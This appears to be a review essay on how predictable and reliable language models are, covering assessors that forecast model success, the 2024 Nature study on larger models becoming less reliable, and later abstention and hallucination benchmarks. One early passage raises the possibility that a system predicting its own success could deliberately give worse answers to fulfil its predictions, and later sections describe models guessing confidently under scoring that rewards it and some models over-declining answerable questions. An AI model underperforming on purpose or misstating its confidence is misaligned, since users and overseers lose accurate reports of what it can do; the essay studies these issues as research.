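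A system that often fails can still be useful if its users know where it works. The authors call this safe region the validity envelope. It is the largest part of the distribution of cases where the expected validity, according to the predictor, is at least *ω* and the predictor's loss is at most *σ*. Without the limit on loss, a predictor that gave every case a 99% chance of success would put every case inside the envelope.

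The predictions can come from people, the system itself or an external model called an assessor. People are not very good at predicting when a system will succeed, and did only slightly better than chance with GPT-4 in a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini (2024). A system's own confidence can work well, as it did for GPT-3, but it is available only after a run, and later training on human preferences can make it less accurate. A system that learns to predict its own success might also give worse answers to make its predictions come true. An assessor avoids these problems and can learn from other systems' results, but someone has to collect those results first.

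The paper's example of agents competing in navigation tasks shows how much such an assessor can improve predictions. Predicting from the average success of all agents gives a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own average lowers it to 0.176. A model that also uses the reward's size, distance and position reaches 0.154, a smaller improvement than the one from taking the agent into account.

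The abstract argues that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". An obvious counterexample is a system that always fails, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The paper raises this objection and answers that developers should look for the best trade-off between validity and predictability. That answer is sensible, but it gives up any general priority for predictability. The argument does support the paper's more modest claim that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems is better. How much accuracy is worth giving up for predictability depends on how harmful an unexpected failure would be. A user may prefer a more accurate system with scattered errors if its answers are easy to check, but a passenger in a self-driving car can't easily check the system's decisions.

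Simplifying a system does not necessarily make its success easier to predict. The output of a classifier that always answers "positive" is completely predictable, but predicting when that answer will be right requires solving the original classification problem.

### Predictions on unfamiliar questions

The test cases in *Reject Before You Run* came from the same kinds of task as the training cases, but a user may need predictions for a new model or a new kind of question. In three later projects, none of which Ferri co-authored, his collaborators studied how well assessors work in these situations.

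In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to predict where a new model will succeed from a small number of its results. An assessor for one model normally needs thousands of that model's results, and companies replace their models often. They trained a general assessor on the results of older models. Its inputs are the new model's successes and failures on 100 reference questions and an embedding of the question at hand, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. They tested it on 30 models with one set of questions and 14 OpenAI models with another. On familiar kinds of question, the general assessor was only slightly worse than one trained on the new model's full results. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

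When the researchers held out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, the predictions became much worse. They were still somewhat useful in a few of these tests, but in others even the assessors with full results for the model predicted poorly. The researchers suggested that language models may be inherently hard to predict, but said better descriptions of the questions might help.

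*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores a language model and its assessor as a pair. It uses the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the model's accuracy on the questions the assessor accepts against the share it rejects. The GPT-3 rejection table gives one point on such a curve, an accuracy of 69.2% with 21.5% of cases rejected. The main score is the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors below 5%, 10% or 20%, which puts the trade-off from the 2023 paper into practice. A model that always fails scores zero, because it would answer every accepted question incorrectly.

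The team paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each and trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Most of the assessors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. With errors limited to 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions, but this was partly because the strongest model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply when the limit was 10%. On a second benchmark that the assessors had not been trained on, scores were lower and different pairs did best.

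These results are much weaker than the AUC of 0.916 for GPT-3. One likely reason is that a date's format and the number of examples in a prompt are visible clues to how hard a conversion will be, while an exam question's embedding captures its topic better than its difficulty. The 2023 paper defines unpredictability relative to a family of predictors, so an assessor's poor performance does not show that a model is inherently unpredictable.

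ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, replaces embeddings with a description of what each question demands. It rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to a top category of 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth feature records how hard it is to guess the answer. The language model GPT-4o used written rubrics to annotate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

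After testing a model on these questions, one can estimate its ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike in IRT, these estimates do not depend on how other systems performed. They also help explain confusing average scores. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small DeepSeek model that scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. The first benchmark mostly demands reasoning at level 2 or below, while the last often demands level 4 or 5. The third requires less reasoning than the second but a lot of scientific knowledge, so the model did slightly worse on it.

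In the preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of assessor for each of 15 language models. The first was a random forest that used the demand levels, the second a random forest that used embeddings, and the third a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. Their average AUCs, weighted towards the more accurate models, were:

| Test questions | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
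|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On new benchmarks, the embeddings were no better than chance, while the demand levels still had considerable predictive power for the same models and questions. Much of the failure on unfamiliar questions therefore came from the assessors' inputs, not the models. Once the annotations existed, training with the demand levels took 4 seconds per language model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned assessor.

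The figures probably overstate how well the assessors tell apart questions of the same kind. Each AUC covers questions from many tasks, so an assessor can score well by separating harder benchmarks from easier ones. This would explain why embeddings reached 0.805 on familiar tasks here but at best about 0.7 within MMLU-Pro.

Predictions also weakened more for models trained to reason at length before answering. On new benchmarks, the AUC of the demand-based assessor fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of predicting strong models to a shortage of very hard questions, and propose extending the scales beyond 5. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so that shortage is now more serious. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand levels to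 train assessors that estimate risk before a model answers.

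## The 2024 Nature study of language model reliability and later evidence

Most people who use a language model have no assessor to predict when it is likely to fail, so they rely on their own sense of which questions are hard. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, examined how well that sense predicts where models fail, and whether it predicts this better for newer models. Ferri was one of its six authors.

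In the title, "reliable" means that a model's errors follow a pattern that people can foresee and work around. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models can add 50-digit numbers, and people who have seen this are surprised when one fails on "Add 3913 and 92". Accuracy still rose with size and further training, so the title does not mean that newer models were worse on average.

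### Models, questions and difficulty ratings

The team tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by researchers. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others by training them to follow instructions or to produce answers that people rate highly, and in some cases by filtering their output. Three of the LLaMA models and six of the BLOOM models existed in both forms, so the team could separate the effect of shaping from the effect of size.

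The questions came from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | What makes an instance harder | Example, with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | More carrying | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | More letters | "ngiotuq" (50) |
| Geography | 2,341 | A less well-known city | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | Effect of shining a light through a diamond (37) |
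| Transforming text | 730 | Longer texts, more changes | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) |

The difficulty values come from the first of two human studies, which compared people's expectations with their performance. A value of 35 means that participants expected about 35% of people to fail. Most participants were not experts, which raises some values. The paper's three example geography questions all have values above 91, so an "easy" question in that benchmark may be easy only compared with the rest.

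Each model received every question in 15 natural wordings, without a system prompt. Simple text-matching rules sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals, hedging and text that does not answer the question.

### No safe zone, with one near exception

Models were less accurate on questions that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. But a high correlation still allows many errors on easy questions. If a model solves 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, its users are right about which are harder but can't trust any single easy answer. Difficulty concordance is a stricter measure, which is perfect only if a model succeeds on every question up to some difficulty and fails on every question beyond it.

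The shaped-up models were more accurate than the raw ones but had lower concordance. At the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model got 60% of the answers right, after a deduction for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, except in science, where it was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. The paper's summary says that even the latest models had no reliable operating area, which is true only if "reliable" means free of errors.

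High concordance, like predictability in general, is not valuable in itself, since a model that can add only single digits could have it.

In the second human study, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer, and the rate of this mistake was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On other tasks, people could tell that a question was hard but still often accepted a wrong answer to it.

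### Wrong answers in place of avoidance

Avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to the shaped-up models of 2022 and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced much of it. The same change was weaker in the LLaMA family. The models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, although they got more of the hard ones wrong.

To track this, the team computed the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

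incorrect ÷ (avoidant + incorrect).

They called it ultracrepidarianism, after the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. An invented example with 100 questions shows how it behaves:

| Invented model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Newer | 60 | 5 | 35 | 88% |

Accuracy doubles, but the measure triples, and the user gets 35 wrong answers instead of 20. When they don't avoid the question, the two models are right about equally often, 60% of the time for the older model and 63% for the newer. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and an avoidant answer earns zero, the newer model is better as long as a wrong answer loses less than two points. The measure alone is not enough to decide which model is better, because it ignores correct answers.

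The shaped-up LLaMA and BLOOM models avoided answering much less often than their raw counterparts and gave many more wrong answers. Larger models were more accurate but did not give fewer wrong answers, and among the raw models the share of wrong answers rose considerably with scale.

Raw models often produced text that nobody could read as an answer, so much of the avoidance that disappeared was not caution. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they did not know. Zhou and colleagues counted this as progress, though it was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall drop in avoidance. However, users can recognize unusable text as a failure more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

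### The effect of wording

The study also measured prompting stability, the chance that a response stays in the same group when the wording changes. For correctness, the study averaged the chance that a correct answer stays correct and the chance that a response that is not correct stays that way, then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. A model that solves the same 80% of the questions in every wording has a stability of 100. A model that solves every question in 12 of the 15 wordings is also right 80% of the time, but its stability is 0 because whether it succeeds depends entirely on the wording.

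The raw GPT and LLaMA models were very sensitive to prompt wording, even for addition, while the shaped-up models were more stable. But some variability remained at all levels of difficulty, and certain wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions and more on easy ones. In the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Ferri said that users can be influenced by prompts that "work well in complex tasks" but lead to incorrect answers in simple ones. A user who tests a prompt on a hard question therefore can't assume it will be safe for easy ones.

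### Remedies and reactions

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were unreliable because developers were aiming for high benchmark scores and models that always seem helpful. They did not conclude that larger or more instructable models must be unreliable. They mainly proposed including difficulty concordance, and the errors that people fail to notice, in the training objective. This would require much larger collections of human difficulty ratings and human checks of model output, which could also be used to train AI supervisors. For medicine and other critical fields, they suggested models with a reject option. They also warned against relying on human oversight where the truth is critical.

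Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected four outside experts' reactions to the study. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called it rigorous, but noted that its participants were not experts and that it left out newer models. His colleague Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought it very relevant, but doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, additions or geography, tasks that are unusually hard for the models. Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid said it confirmed what he already suspected.

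Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid made the most specific criticism. The journal had received the paper in June 2023 and published it 15 months later. Haya Coll expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used a similar approach, but not necessarily for the reasoning model o1. He tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

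Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had already listed the absence of reasoning models and of models that use external tools as a limitation. They also did not know how often real users write prompts like the 15 they had chosen. In a separate document, they gave examples of similar failures in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama 3.1 model. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", and o1-mini spent 103 seconds on a very hard question and gave a wrong answer. These anecdotes were chosen because they show the problem. They prove that such errors still occurred but not how often, so the press release went too far in presenting them as a finding that the problems persisted in these models. Haya Coll's informal test has the same weakness.

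### Abstention since 2024

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran a larger test of when models decline to answer. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, along with answerable ones for comparison. One unanswerable question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Increasing Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed recall.

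Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. In one of them, a longer reasoning budget raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or lowered it, though results for o1 were mixed. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt that were missing from the definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on that information.

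AbstentionBench supports the 2024 finding that more capable models do not automatically abstain when they should, and extends it to reasoning models. It also complicates the claim that shaping reduces avoidance. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through its training stages. Training on example answers and on human preferences increased abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question, though not for those with missing context. Abstention fell in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. The effect of shaping therefore depends on what the training rewards. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped, whereas the Nature study used none. The two studies also test different abilities, since almost all of the Nature questions have an answer, which the model may or may not be able to find.

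In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest why models guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess cannot lower the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticized four older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, for the same reason.

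Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. This is the reject option with the threshold stated in the question. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the invented newer model beats the older one by 25 points to 10. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, and the newer model loses by −255 to −150.

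The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses a penalty of one point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 expert-level factual questions to 36 models, telling them to answer only if they were confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is nearly the same as the Nature study's measure, except that partly correct answers also count in the denominator. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, has since published results for newer models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and on Artificial Analysis' earlier results page. Some of the rates and one accuracy below follow from the published scores by simple arithmetic:

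| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Early 2026 | 57% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | about 59% | 11% |

The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so small differences between versions mean little. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 18 points while the hallucination rate stayed above 80%, a pattern similar to that of 2024. Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception, giving wrong answers to only about 5% of all questions, compared with 22% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also has the highest net score of any model listed.

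Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%. It also matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes its gains partly to fewer hallucinations. A model can therefore be highly capable and still abstain often, at least when instructed to be cautious. The 2024 finding that stronger models give wrong answers where weaker ones avoid answering no longer holds in general, though it still describes some leading models.

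Frequent abstention also has a drawback. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. Two smaller models in the same test each matched the facts in 38.8% of their responses, but Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions and Gemma-2-9B to almost 59%. By the Nature study's measure, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, Llama scored 49% and Gemma 96%.

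A model can also decline questions it should answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it was expected to answer. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B was much more selective, abstaining on 94% of the questions it should have declined and less than 4% of those it was expected to answer. It still got fewer than half of the answerable questions right.

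### Easy questions since 2024

There is less evidence on easy questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found by spelling out the word. The error occurs partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters. Reasoning can thus prevent some errors on easy questions, although in AbstentionBench it made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

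*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test called Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time they are asked. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. Even this model is therefore not fully dependable on easy questions, which agrees with the 2024 finding that models lack an error-free zone. However, requiring a correct answer every time is strict. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it has only a 90% chance of getting ten in a row right. A model that scores 92.4% may therefore make very few errors in everyday use. The Nature study asked each question once per wording and set the models to give their most likely output, so its figures are not comparable with this score.

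Neither AbstentionBench nor AA-Omniscience tests whether ordinary users can foresee a model's errors or notice them afterwards. Neither benchmark repeats the comparison of 15 wordings at each difficulty level, on which Ferri based his remark about prompts. Lower error rates on these benchmarks do not show that human supervision has become safer, because they could also make people check less carefully.
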